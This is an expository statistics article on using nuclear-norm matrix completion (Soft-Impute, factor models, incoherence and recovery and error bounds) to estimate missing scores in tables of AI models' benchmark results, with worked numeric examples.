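# Estimating latent AI capabilities from incomplete benchmark scores with the nuclear norm, and when the statistical guarantees hold

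## Score matrices, latent factors and the nuclear norm

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, academic groups and independent evaluators run AI models on benchmarks and publish the results, usually as percentages. These results form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Most of its cells are empty, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The cells that hold a score make up the observation pattern, written $\Omega$, and their share of the table is the fill rate.

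Matrix completion means estimating the empty cells of a table from the filled ones. It drew wide attention through a competition run by Netflix, whose table had about 480,000 viewers as rows and 18,000 films as columns, with ratings in 1.2% of the cells. The empty cells can't be estimated unless the table's entries depend on one another, so statisticians assume that a few hidden characteristics of the rows and columns produce nearly all of the entries. In Netflix's table these might be film genres and viewers' tastes for them, while in a table of AI benchmark scores they would be capabilities that raise a model's scores on many benchmarks.

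### The factor model

Write $Y_{ij}$ for the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. The factor model splits it up as follows:

$$Y_{ij} = a_i + b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_{ik}\,w_{jk} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The offsets $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the additive effects, where $a_i$ measures how well model $i$ does in general and $b_j$ measures how easy benchmark $j$ is. The factor $f_{ik}$ is the amount of latent capability $k$ that model $i$ has, and the loading $w_{jk}$ is the weight of that capability in benchmark $j$. The last term is noise. Econometricians use the same equation for panels of units followed over time. They call the products of factors and loadings interactive fixed effects, and they usually call the unit terms loadings and the period terms factors.

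The scores in this table are invented, free of noise, and follow the model exactly with a single factor.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Coding | Debugging | Offset $a_i$ | Factor $f_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91 | 61 | 69 | 59 | +15 | +1 |
| Model B | 69 | 39 | 71 | 61 | +5 | −1 |
| Model C | 59 | 29 | 61 | 51 | −5 | −1 |
| Model D | 61 | 31 | 39 | 29 | −15 | +1 |
| Offset $b_j$ | 70 | 40 | 60 | 50 | | |
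| Loading $w_j$ | +6 | +6 | −6 | −6 | | |

Model A beats model B by 22 points on both mathematics benchmarks and loses to it by 2 on both programming benchmarks. Offsets alone would put A ahead by 10 points on every benchmark. The factor accounts for the difference by raising the scores of A and D on mathematics and those of B and C on programming.

The singular value decomposition finds such structure by writing a matrix as a sum of simple layers, $X = \sum_k d_k u_k v_k^\top$, where each layer multiplies a pattern over rows ($u_k$) by a pattern over columns ($v_k$). The row patterns have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the column patterns. The non-negative numbers $d_k$ are the singular values, which measure how much each layer contributes. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero. After the offsets are removed, the table above has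 rank 1, and its only nonzero singular value is 24. With the offsets left in, the singular values are 228.7, 24, 8.7 and 0, so the rank is 3. Noise in real scores makes every singular value positive, so a more useful measure in practice is the effective rank, the number of layers needed to reproduce the table up to noise.

It may be possible to complete a low-rank matrix because there are few numbers to estimate. A matrix with $n$ rows, $m$ columns and rank $r$ has $r(n+m-r)$ degrees of freedom. For 100 models, 50 benchmarks and three factors, that is 441, compared with 5,000 cells.

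### From rank to the nuclear norm

One approach is to find the lowest-rank matrix that fits the observed scores to within some tolerance. For a complete table, this is easy to do by computing the singular value decomposition and dropping the smallest layers, but that method does not work when cells are empty. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, explain why minimising rank under linear constraints is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the unknown matrix is diagonal, its rank is the number of nonzero entries, so minimising rank means finding the sparsest solution of a system of linear equations, which was already known to be NP-hard. Every exact method they knew of took time at least doubly exponential in the size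 of the problem.

Rank is hard to minimize partly because it is discontinuous and non-convex. Segert and Wycoff (2025) point out the discontinuity in *A Probabilistic Basis for Low-Rank Matrix Learning*. For example, a matrix with singular values 24 and 0.001 has rank 2, but rounding the second value to zero reduces the rank to 1. Rank is non-convex because averaging two matrices of rank 1 usually gives a matrix of rank 2, so the matrices between two candidates that satisfy a rank constraint usually violate it. Search methods that improve a guess step by step can then stop at a local minimum. Moon and Weidner (2026), in *Nuclear Norm Regularized Estimation of Panel Regression Models*, attribute the non-convexity of the standard least-squares estimator in panel regression to the rank constraint.

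The usual remedy is to replace the rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, with the nuclear norm $\|X\|_*$, which adds them up. Write $\|X\|$ for the largest singular value. No singular value exceeds it, so

$$\|X\|_* \le \operatorname{rank}(X)\,\|X\|.$$

The nuclear norm therefore never exceeds the rank for matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1. Recht and colleagues cite a theorem that it is the largest convex function with this property on that set. The nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value equals the rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal, and is smaller otherwise. For the raw table above, this ratio is 261.5/228.7, or 1.14, although the rank is 3.

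The nuclear norm is convex, though this is not obvious from its definition because the individual singular values, apart from the largest, are not convex functions of the matrix. Moon and Weidner show this by writing the nuclear norm of $X$ as the maximum of $\operatorname{trace}(A^\top X)$ over all matrices $A$ whose singular values are at most 1. For each $A$, the trace is linear in $X$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

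Geometry also helps explain why substituting the nuclear norm for rank favours low-rank matrices. *Exploiting the structure effectively and efficiently in low rank matrix recovery* (2018) describes the set of matrices with nuclear norm at most 1 as the convex hull of the rank-one matrices of unit norm. These rank-one matrices are the set's extreme points, so searching over the set tends to give a combination of only a few of them, which has low rank. The lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, sets many coefficients to exactly zero for the same reason.

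Leaving the offsets aside for a moment, the estimator is the matrix $L$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 \sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} (Y_{ij}-L_{ij})^2 + \lambda\,\|L\|_* .$$

The first term measures the misfit on observed cells only. The constant $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how strongly complexity is penalized. In *Spectral Regularization Algorithms for Learning Large Incomplete Matrices*, Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) argue against the stricter alternative of matching every observed score exactly, saying that it will almost always overfit.

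A more familiar penalty, the sum of squared entries, would be useless here because it fills every missing cell with zero, as Athey, Bayati and colleagues (2017) note in *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models*. It penalizes each cell separately, and a missing cell has no misfit term to offset the penalty. The nuclear norm links the cells through the rows and columns they share.

### Soft-Impute

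When the matrix $W$ is complete, the exact solution to the penalised problem keeps the patterns $u_k$ and $v_k$ and replaces each singular value $d_k$ with $\max(d_k-\lambda, 0)$. This is because the squared distance between two matrices is at least the squared distance between their ordered lists of singular values. The best candidate therefore shares the patterns of $W$, and the singular value $s \ge 0$ in each layer can be chosen separately to minimise $\tfrac12(d_k-s)^2+\lambda s$.

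Soft-Impute, the algorithm of Mazumder and colleagues, extends this to tables with holes by repeating four steps:

1. Fill the empty cells with the current estimates, starting from zero. Keep the observed scores as they are.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the filled table.
3. Subtract $\lambda$ from every singular value and set any negative result to zero.
4. Multiply the layers back together to get new estimates, and return to the first step until the estimates stop changing.

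Suppose that model B's debugging score of 61 is missing from the invented table, and take the offsets as known to keep the arithmetic short. The offsets predict 55 for this score, so the residual to recover is +6. Subtracting the offsets from the other fifteen scores leaves +6 or −6 in each cell. With a zero in the empty cell, the singular values of the table are 22.7, 4.7, 0 and 0. The second is an artefact, since the zero breaks an otherwise perfect one-factor pattern. Subtracting $\lambda = 5$ from each singular value and replacing negative results with zero gives 17.7, 0, 0 and 0, which removes the artefact. Multiplying out then gives 3.1 for the empty cell. Filling the cell with 3.1 and repeating the procedure gives 3.8, then 4.0, and the values converge to 4.1. The estimated score is therefore 59.1.

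The method needs no step size, and its objective never rises between rounds. Mazumder and colleagues prove that after $k$ rounds the objective exceeds its minimum by at most $2D^2/(k+1)$, where $D$ is the distance between the starting matrix and the solution. In practice, one solves the problem for a decreasing series of $\lambda$ values, starting each run from the previous solution. The algorithm is still in use, for example in *Eigenvector Spatial Filters Nuclear Norm Matrix Completion* (2026), which applies it to air quality data.

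Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They fit the model to part of the observed scores, predict the rest, and keep the value with the smallest error. Athey and colleagues size the fitting subsets so that each contains the same fraction of the observed cells as the fraction of the whole table that is observed. This imitates the real task, but it leaves little data for fitting when the table is sparse. At a fill rate of 20%, each trial fit would use 4% of all cells. Cross-validation also tests only on observed cells, so it tunes $\lambda$ for scores that somebody chose to report. Values of $\lambda$ do not carry over between papers that scale the misfit differently. Athey and colleagues divide it by the number of observed cells, so their version of the third step subtracts $\lambda|\Omega|/2$.

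The estimate of 59.1 falls short of the true 61, although the data contain no noise, because the method subtracts $\lambda$ from every layer's singular value. This pull towards zero is called shrinkage. Mazumder and colleagues compare its benefit to that of the lasso, since shrinking the singular values reduces their variance and lets the fit include more layers without becoming erratic. Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares*, saw this on the Netflix ratings, where a version that truncated the layers without shrinking them overfitted far sooner. Their best fit improved on Netflix's own system by only 1%, when the prize required 10%.

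One drawback is that the fit may retain more layers than the true rank. Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani (2009), in *Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices*, suggest undoing the shrinkage afterwards by holding the estimated patterns fixed and refitting the singular values to the observed cells by least squares. In the example, this moves the estimate from 59.1 to 60.3. Another option is to use penalties between the nuclear norm and the rank, which shrink large singular values less. Mazumder, Saldana and Weng (2018), in *Matrix Completion with Nonconvex Regularization*, report that such penalties predicted better than the nuclear norm on a wide range of synthetic and real data, though the problem is then no longer convex. The case for the nuclear norm therefore rests more on reliable computation and available theory than on the best attainable accuracy.

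### The same penalty in terms of factors

Many programs never form the matrix $L$. They estimate a table of factors $F$, with one row per model, and a table of loadings $W$, with one row per benchmark, and penalise the squared entries of both:

$$\tfrac12 \sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} \big(Y_{ij}-(FW^\top)_{ij}\big)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|F\|_F^2+\|W\|_F^2\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. This looks like a different method, but with enough columns in $F$ and $W$ it is nuclear-norm penalisation again. The link is the identity

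$$\|L\|_* = \min_{FW^\top = L}\ \tfrac12\left(\|F\|_F^2+\|W\|_F^2\right).$$

To prove it, let $L = UDV^\top$ be the singular value decomposition, keeping only the nonzero singular values, and take any $F$ and $W$ with $FW^\top = L$. Then

$$\|L\|_* = \operatorname{trace}(U^\top L V) = \operatorname{trace}\big((U^\top F)(V^\top W)^\top\big) \le \|U^\top F\|_F\,\|V^\top W\|_F \le \|F\|_F\,\|W\|_F \le \tfrac12\left(\|F\|_F^2+\|W\|_F^2\right).$$

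The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because multiplying by $U^\top$ or $V^\top$ projects onto a subspace and cannot increase size. The third holds because a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. Equality holds when $F = UD^{1/2}$ and $W = VD^{1/2}$, since then $FW^\top = L$ and each factor has squared size equal to the sum of the singular values.

In the invented table, the factor has squared size 4 and the loadings have squared size 144, so half the sum is 74. Multiplying the factor by $\sqrt6$ and dividing the loadings by $\sqrt6$ leaves every score unchanged and makes both squared sizes 24. Half the sum is then 24, which is the minimum and equals the nuclear norm.

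"Enough columns" means at least as many as the rank of a solution to the nuclear-norm problem. With fewer, the factored problem limits the rank as well as penalising it, so its solution can differ from the nuclear-norm solution. The factored problem is quick to compute because, with the factors fixed, each benchmark's loadings come from an ordinary penalised regression, and with the loadings fixed, so do each model's factors. But the problem is not convex in $F$ and $W$ together, and Hastie and colleagues warn that their alternating algorithm can stop at a point that does not solve the convex problem. They give a condition for checking whether a stopping point is a solution.

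### Why the offsets stay outside the penalty

Additive effects are themselves a low-rank matrix, of rank at most 2, so $L$ could in principle absorb them. Athey and colleagues keep them apart because they want to regularise $L$ and do not want to regularise the fixed effects. The estimator in full is then

$$\min_{a,\,b,\,L}\ \tfrac12 \sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} (Y_{ij}-a_i-b_j-L_{ij})^2 + \lambda\,\|L\|_* .$$

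The difference is visible even on the complete, noise-free table. With everything inside the penalty and $\lambda=5$, the largest singular value falls from 228.7 to 223.7, and the average of the sixteen scores falls from 55 to 53.8, because the penalty pulls scores towards 0%, an arbitrary point on the scale. With the offsets outside the penalty, the average stays at 55 and only the interactive part shrinks, from ±6 to ±4.75. If the factors carry no information about an empty cell, its estimate then depends only on the general levels of the model and the benchmark.

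Estimating the offsets alone is a standard calculation. Hastie and colleagues alternate between averaging over rows and over columns, using only observed cells, and this converges except in degenerate cases. A constant can move between the $a_i$ and the $b_j$ without changing any prediction, so the average of one set is fixed at zero. If a benchmark has only one reported score, its offset can match that score perfectly, so the score provides no information about the benchmark's loadings. The same applies to a model with only one result.

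Offsets also affect what the factors mean. A general ability that raises a model's scores equally on all benchmarks goes into $a_i$, and the remaining factors describe relative strengths, as in the contrast between mathematics and programming above.

### Naming the factors

Large loadings on mathematics and logic benchmarks do not by themselves justify calling an estimated factor "reasoning". Suppose there are two factors, one for mathematics and one for programming, and an AI model has 3 units of the first and 1 of the second. A mathematics benchmark with loadings (1, 0) contributes 3 points to its score, and a programming benchmark with loadings (0, 1) contributes 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the model's factors become 2.83 and 1.41, the mathematics loadings become (0.71, 0.71), and the programming loadings become (0.71, −0.71). The contributions are still 3 and 1, but the first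 factor now looks like general ability and the second like relative strength in mathematics over programming.

In symbols, $(FR)(WR)^\top = FW^\top$ for every rotation matrix $R$. Hastie and colleagues note that the penalised solutions are also equivalent under rotation, since it leaves the squared sizes of $F$ and $W$ unchanged. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between the rotated versions, because they all predict the same score in every cell.

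Software does return one answer, usually the layers of the singular value decomposition in order of size. When the singular values differ, these are unique except for their signs, but only because of a convention that the factors are uncorrelated (once centred) and the loadings are at right angles. There is no reason to expect mathematical and programming skill in AI models to meet these conditions. Naming the factors requires a further assumption, for instance that certain benchmarks load on one capability only. Even with a single factor, the sign and the unit must still be chosen. Given enough scores, one can determine the matrix $L$ and the space that the factors span.

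### Why cells are empty, and what one wants from the table

The discussion so far takes the observation pattern as given, but whether the estimates are trustworthy depends on how that pattern arose. Statisticians distinguish three cases, each concerning a cell's propensity, which is the probability that it is observed.

Scores are missing completely at random if their absence is unrelated to any score, seen or unseen. Some scores may still be more likely to be missing than others, for example because one benchmark costs more to run than another. Panish and Villani (2025), in *Matrix Completion*, use a narrower version in which each score is observed independently and with the same probability. Scores are missing at random if their absence depends only on observed data. This happens when an evaluator runs a hard benchmark only on models that passed an easier one, and publishes the easier benchmark's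 results. Scores are missing not at random if their absence still depends on the unseen scores after accounting for everything observed. This happens when a developer withholds a result it dislikes. We cannot tell from the table alone whether this has happened, because checking would require the missing scores.

A score table may be impossible to complete even when the scores are missing for a harmless reason. If every entry of a matrix is zero except one, that entry can be recovered only by observing it. Incoherence conditions exclude such matrices.

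The standard also depends on the purpose. For prediction, the estimate should be close to the score that an empty cell would hold. Factor recovery requires estimating the latent capabilities themselves, up to the rotation just described, and their number. Inference requires an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Athey and colleagues observe that the matrix completion literature focuses only on imputing missing entries, not on estimating factors and loadings consistently, that is, with errors that vanish as the data grow. *Data-driven model selection within the matrix completion method* (2024) likewise recommends regularisation for imputing missing cells rather than for estimating the underlying factors.

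In the worked example, the prediction for model B was 59.1 against a true score of 61, which many users would accept. But the fitted factor puts model B's lean towards programming at 93% of model C's, when the true leans are equal, so someone ranking models by specialisation would wrongly place C above B. The problem is worst for inference. The data have no noise, so the whole error of 1.9 points is bias from the penalty, and an interval that allows only for noise would have zero width and miss the true score. Refitting the singular values raises the estimate to 60.3, but an error of 0.7 points remains because the patterns still come from the shrunken fit. A valid interval needs debiasing, a correction that removes the shrinkage and gives an estimate with a known distribution.

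## Recovery theorems when cells are missing at random

Most theorems about the nuclear norm assume the narrow version of missing completely at random, in which each cell independently has a score with the same probability $p$. They also leave out the additive effects. To apply them to AI scores, one can either subtract known offsets from the matrix first or count the offsets as up to two extra factors.

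### Incoherence

Random sampling alone is not enough for recovery. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, point out that if a matrix has only one nonzero cell, someone who sees a random 90% of the cells will still see only zeros 10% of the time. A matrix with a single nonzero row is nearly as bad, because recovery requires seeing every cell in that row. The equivalent in a score matrix would be a capability that only one model has. That model's results would be the only evidence of how much each benchmark depends on the capability, so nobody could predict its missing scores.

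Incoherence measures how far a matrix is from such cases. Let $u_{ik}$ be the entry for model $i$ in the row pattern $u_k$ of the singular value decomposition. For $n$ models and rank $r$,

$$\mu(U) = \frac{n}{r}\,\max_{i}\ \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_{ik}^2 .$$

Each pattern has length one, so the sums for all the models add up to $r$ and average $r/n$. The parameter $\mu$ is therefore the largest sum divided by the average sum. It ranges from 1, when all models have equal sums, to $n/r$, when some factor or combination of factors is nonzero for only one model. The same formula applies to the benchmarks, and $\mu_0$ is an upper bound on both values.

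In the invented table of four models and four benchmarks, every entry of the interactive part's two patterns is $\pm\tfrac12$, so $\mu = 4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$ on both sides. If there are instead 100 models and one factor, and 99 models have one unit of it while the last has ten, the last model accounts for $100/199$ of the factor's sum of squares, and $\mu$ is about 50. The singular values do not appear in the formula, so a weak factor concentrated in one model raises $\mu$ as much as a strong one.

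### A two-by-two table

The observed cells must also connect all rows and columns into one network, where a row and a column are linked if their shared cell is observed. *Stable rank one matrix completion is solved by two rounds of semidefinite programming relaxation* (Cosse and Demanet, 2018) cites the result that the observed cells determine a rank-one matrix without zeros if and only if this condition holds. If two groups of models share no benchmarks, for example, one can double the factor in one group and halve the loadings of its benchmarks without changing any observed score.

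Even when the observed cells determine the matrix, minimising the nuclear norm may give a different one. The smallest example has three known positive cells and one unknown, $x$:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $a$ | $b$ |
| Model B | $c$ | $x$ |

If one factor produces the table, the rows are proportional and $x = bc/a$. To find the value that minimises the nuclear norm, note that the squares of the two singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, and that their product is the absolute value of the determinant. Hence

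$$\|X\|_*^2 = a^2+b^2+c^2+x^2+2\,|ax-bc| .$$

For $x$ below $bc/a$, the part that depends on $x$ is $x^2-2ax$, which is smallest at $x=a$. Above $bc/a$ it is $x^2+2ax$, which rises with $x$. The method therefore returns the smaller of $a$ and $bc/a$, which is $bc/a$ when $bc \le a^2$.

In a two-by-two example, model B has twice as much of the factor as model A, and benchmark 2 has twice the loading of benchmark 1. If model B's score on benchmark 2 is missing, the known cells are 1, 2 and 2. The one-factor answer is 4, but the method returns 1, because filling in 1 gives a nuclear norm of 4 and filling in 4 gives 5. The method therefore chooses a rank-2 matrix over the rank-1 matrix. If model A's score on benchmark 1 is missing instead, the known cells are 4, 2 and 2, and the method correctly returns 1.

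Estimating the offsets outside the penalty makes the error smaller in this example but doesn't remove it. Offsets alone can fit the three known cells and predict $b+c-a = 3$. This prediction is below the one-factor answer by $(b-a)(c-a)/a$, which is positive whenever $b$ and $c$ both exceed $a$. An evaluator who skips an expensive run of a strong model on the benchmark that best suits it could underestimate the missing score, even without noise.

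Minimising the nuclear norm can give an arbitrarily large error. Cosse and Demanet show this with a two-by-two table whose known cells are 1, $\delta$ and 1, with the missing cell diagonally opposite $\delta$. The one-factor answer for the missing cell is $1/\delta$, which grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero, but the nuclear norm is smallest when the cell is $\delta$. *Low-Rank Inducing Norms with Optimality Interpretations* (2016) gives a larger example, with 33 of 100 cells missing, in which minimising the nuclear norm produced a matrix of nearly full rank with a large error. A related convex penalty, designed for rank 5, recovered the true matrix exactly.

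The alternative formula $bc/a$ can amplify noise because it divides by a measured score. Cosse and Demanet show that if $a$ is small and noise lowers it by 90%, the estimate is ten times too large. They propose a larger convex programme that recovers any rank-one matrix that has no zero entries and is uniquely determined by its observed cells. Their bound on its error is proportional to the noise, but it also grows as the 3.5th power of the total number of rows and columns.

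### Exact recovery from a random sample

The recovery theorems give conditions under which these failures become unlikely. The basic version assumes no noise, and the estimator minimises $\|X\|_*$ over all matrices $X$ that match the true matrix $M$ on every observed cell. The penalised estimator does the same in the limit as $\lambda$ falls to zero.

The proofs rely on a certificate, a second matrix $Y$ whose existence guarantees that $M$ is a solution. Write $M = \sum_k d_k u_k v_k^\top$. The certificate must be zero in every empty cell and have the form

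$$Y = \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_k v_k^\top + W,$$

where the patterns of $W$ are at right angles to those of $M$ and its singular values are at most 1. If such a $Y$ exists, then for every $X$ that matches the observed cells,

$$\|X\|_* \ \ge\ \operatorname{trace}(Y^\top X) = \operatorname{trace}(Y^\top M) = \|M\|_* .$$

The inequality holds because the nuclear norm is the maximum of such traces over all matrices whose singular values are at most 1. The first equality holds because $X$ and $M$ differ only in empty cells, where $Y$ is zero. The second holds because $W$ contributes nothing to the trace and each $u_k v_k^\top$ contributes $d_k$. So no candidate has a smaller nuclear norm than $M$. Slightly stronger conditions ensure that $M$ is the only solution.

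In the two-by-two table, the pattern part of $Y$ has an entry proportional to $bc$ in the missing cell. The matrix $W$ has one free number $w$, and its entry there is $w a^2$ on the same scale. The two cancel only if $w = -bc/a^2$, and since $|w| \le 1$, this again requires $bc \le a^2$. In a larger table, $W$ must also cancel the pattern part in every empty cell, which is harder when that part has large entries. Candès and Recht therefore add a second condition, that every entry of $\sum_k u_k v_k^\top$ is at most $\mu_1\sqrt{r/(nm)}$ in size for a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns.

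Let $N$ be the larger of $n$ and $m$, and let $|\Omega|$ be the number of observed cells. Candès and Recht proved that, for ranks up to $N^{1/5}/\mu_0$, minimising the nuclear norm recovers $M$ exactly with high probability if

$$|\Omega| \ \ge\ C\,\mu_0\, N^{6/5}\, r\,\beta\log N .$$

The constant $C$ is unspecified, and $\beta > 2$ sets the probability of success. The required number of cells grows more slowly than the table, so for large $N$ a small fraction is enough. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, removed the limit on the rank, replaced the power of $N$ with a logarithm and gave an explicit constant:

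$$|\Omega| \ \ge\ 32\,\max(\mu_1^2,\mu_0)\; r\,(n+m)\;\beta\,\log^2(2N), \qquad \beta>1 .$$

The logarithm is natural. The following figures are for a 10,000 × 10,000 table of rank 2, with the most favourable parameter values, $\mu_0=\mu_1=1$ and $\beta$ close to 1.

| Quantity | Cells | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom, $r(n+m-r)$ | 39,996 | 0.04% |
| Needed by any method (lower bound) | about 99,000 | 0.1% |
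| Recht's expression without the 32 | 3.9 million | 3.9% |
| Recht's expression with the 32 | 125.5 million | 125.5% |

With its constant of 32, the theorem requires more cells than the table has, and at $\beta = 1$ it gives no useful probability of success. Setting $\beta = 2$ limits the chance of failure to about 0.05%, but doubles the requirement to 251% of the table's cells. The formula is therefore useful for showing that the required number of cells grows in proportion to the rank and to the number of rows plus columns, up to logarithms, but not for judging whether a particular table has enough scores. For example, a table of 100 models and 50 benchmarks has 5,000 cells, but with three factors the formula requires about 12,600 even without the constant.

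*Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (Chen, 2013) restates the lower bound, which is due to Candès and Tao. For a square table, if $p$ is below the threshold $\tfrac12\mu_0 r\log(2n)/n$ and the threshold is less than 1, then with probability at least 1/4 there are infinitely many pairs of different matrices, all with the allowed rank and incoherence, that agree on every observed cell, so no algorithm could tell them apart. Recht gives a simpler reason for the logarithm. Random sampling needs about $N\log N$ draws just to reach every row and column at least once.

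Chen also showed that the second condition, on $\mu_1$, is unnecessary. With a universal but unspecified constant $c_0$, recovery succeeds with high probability if

$$p \ \ge\ c_0\,\frac{\mu_0\, r\,\log^2(n+m)}{\min(n,m)} .$$

This matches the lower bound except for a constant and one logarithmic factor. The improvement matters most when the row and column patterns line up. Chen tested a 900 by 900 matrix with $r$ equal blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, for which $\mu_0 = 1$ and $\mu_1^2 = r$. Recht's requirement grows with $r^2$ for this matrix, but in the simulations the share of cells needed for recovery in at least 19 of 20 trials grew only in proportion to $r$.

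Simulations also suggest that the constants in the theorems are far too pessimistic. Panish and Villani varied the number of sampled cells as a multiple of $nr\log^2 n$ and found that recovery became essentially exact at a modest multiple. Accuracy broke down when they made the matrices more coherent, as the theory predicts. However, their matrices were noise-free and had exactly low rank, which can't be assumed of benchmark scores.

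### Noise and spikiness

With noisy scores, exact recovery is out of reach, and theorems bound the error instead. Negahban and Wainwright (2010), in *Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion*, argue that incoherence is then too strict, because it ignores the singular values. They replace it with a limit on spikiness, which for uniform sampling is

$$\alpha(L) = \frac{\sqrt{nm}\,\max_{ij}|L_{ij}|}{\|L\|_F} ,$$

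the largest entry divided by the root-mean-square entry. It equals 1 when all entries have the same size and $\sqrt{nm}$ when only one entry is nonzero.

Adding a small amount to one cell of an incoherent matrix, in a row and column that are otherwise zero, can change coherence much more than spikiness. The new entry is a separate factor belonging to one model and one benchmark, so $\mu$ jumps to its maximum of $n/r$. Spikiness barely changes if the entry is no larger than a typical one. Missing this factor completely would also hardly affect the average error, so a theorem about average error can hold without excluding it.

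Negahban and Wainwright add a cap on the size of the estimate's entries to the usual nuclear-norm problem. Let $\nu$ be the standard deviation of the noise divided by the root-mean-square entry of $L$, and let $d = (n+m)/2$. For uniform sampling, their bound is

$$\frac{\|\hat L-L\|_F^2}{\|L\|_F^2} \ \le\ c\,\max(\nu^2,1)\;\alpha^2\;\frac{r\,d\log d}{|\Omega|}$$

with high probability, where $c$ is a numerical constant and $\alpha$ is now the assumed limit on spikiness. The last fraction is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of scores, times a logarithm, so doubling the number of scores halves the bound. In simulations on square tables with 40 to 100 rows, they found that the error curves for different sizes nearly coincided when plotted against $|\Omega|/(rd\log d)$.

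The term $\max(\nu^2,1)$ keeps the bound from falling to zero as the noise disappears. Negahban and Wainwright attribute this to the weaker spikiness condition. Two matrices can both satisfy that condition and differ in only one cell, by about the size of a typical entry. A sparse random sample will probably miss that cell, and the two matrices then produce identical data.

Koltchinskii, Lounici and Tsybakov (2010), in *Nuclear-norm penalization and optimal rates for noisy low-rank matrix completion*, also avoid incoherence, by assuming that no entry of $L$ exceeds a known size $a$. Their estimator uses the fact that sampling is uniform. It puts zeros in the empty cells, multiplies the table by $nm/|\Omega|$ to make up for them, and shrinks the singular values once. This amounts to a single round of Soft-Impute on a rescaled table. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound on the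 average squared error per cell is

$$\frac{1}{nm}\|\hat L-L\|_F^2 \ \le\ C\,\max(\sigma,a)^2\,\frac{r\,N\log(n+m)}{|\Omega|} .$$

They also prove that every estimator has an error of at least order $\min(\sigma,a)^2\, rN/|\Omega|$ on some matrix of this kind. When the noise and the entries are of similar size, the two bounds differ only by constant and logarithmic factors.

Their results also cover matrices that are only approximately low-rank, which is the realistic case for test scores. Up to a constant, let $\tau^2 = \max(\sigma,a)^2\,N\log(n+m)/|\Omega|$, the cost of estimating one factor. The average squared error is then at most

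$$\sum_k \min\left(\tau^2,\ \frac{d_k^2}{nm}\right),$$

where $d_k$ are the singular values of $L$. Each factor adds either the cost of estimating it or the cost of leaving it out, whichever is smaller. A long tail of weak factors does little harm provided that their combined contribution to the scores is small.

For scores whose absolute value is at most a known $\eta$, Koltchinskii and colleagues give an error bound with explicit constants, so we can calculate how many observations make it informative. Predicting zero everywhere keeps the average squared error at or below $\eta^2$. For a 10,000 by 10,000 table of rank 2, their bound, which holds with 95% probability, falls below $\eta^2$ once about 6% of the cells are observed. For 100 models, 50 benchmarks and three factors, this would take about 56,000 observations, eleven times the number of cells. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing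 better than predicting zero for an AI score table of this size, though the estimates may still be good.

### Choosing $\lambda$

The noise bounds all use the same principle for the penalty. Noise on the observed cells forms a matrix of its own, and $\lambda$ should exceed that matrix's largest singular value by some margin, so that shrinkage removes layers that consist only of noise. Negahban and Wainwright halve the average squared misfit and use $\lambda = 4\nu\sqrt{d\log d/|\Omega|}$ for uniform sampling, after scaling the matrix. Koltchinskii and colleagues take $\lambda$ proportional to

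$$\max(\sigma,a)\sqrt{\frac{\log(n+m)}{\min(n,m)\,|\Omega|}} .$$

The size of the entries appears beside the noise because filling empty cells with zeros creates errors as large as the entries themselves.

In *Noisy Matrix Completion*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2019) analyse the ordinary estimator, which uses half the sum of squared misfits and does not cap the entries. For an $n$ by $n$ table they set $\lambda = C\sigma\sqrt{np}$, with $C = 5$ in simulations. With that $C$, 1,000 rows, a fill rate $p$ of 20% and noise $\sigma$ of 2 points, $\lambda$ is about 141.

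The penalty shrinks the whole matrix, but only the observed fraction $p$ of the cells pulls the estimate towards the data. Each strong singular value is therefore too low by roughly $\lambda/p$ (707 in this example) rather than $\lambda$. With five strong factors, this adds a root-mean-square error of about 1.6 points per cell, not far below the noise in a single score. Since $\lambda/p = C\sigma\sqrt{n/p}$, the bias grows as fewer cells are observed.

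Any such formula requires an estimate of $\sigma$. The theorems also do not determine the best constant, which is one reason to choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation.

### Errors in a single cell

A small average error doesn't guarantee that any particular missing score is estimated accurately. If the root-mean-square error over a table of 5,000 cells is 1 point, the squared errors add up to 5,000, so the bound allows one cell to be wrong by $\sqrt{5000}$, or about 71 points, if all the others are exact. In the two-by-two example, the error falls on the strong model's score on the benchmark that depends most on its strength, which suggests that large errors might occur in similar cells.

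Chen, Chi and colleagues rule out such concentrated errors by bringing back incoherence. Suppose that the table is $n$ by $n$ and $\mu$-incoherent, the noise is independent across cells and not too large, and the rank and condition number stay bounded as $n$ grows. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, $d_{\min}$. If $n^2p \ge C\mu^2 n\log^3 n$, then with high probability

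$$\max_{ij}|\hat L_{ij}-L_{ij}| \ \le\ C'\,\frac{\sigma}{d_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\mu\, n\log n}{p}}\ \max_{ij}|L_{ij}| .$$

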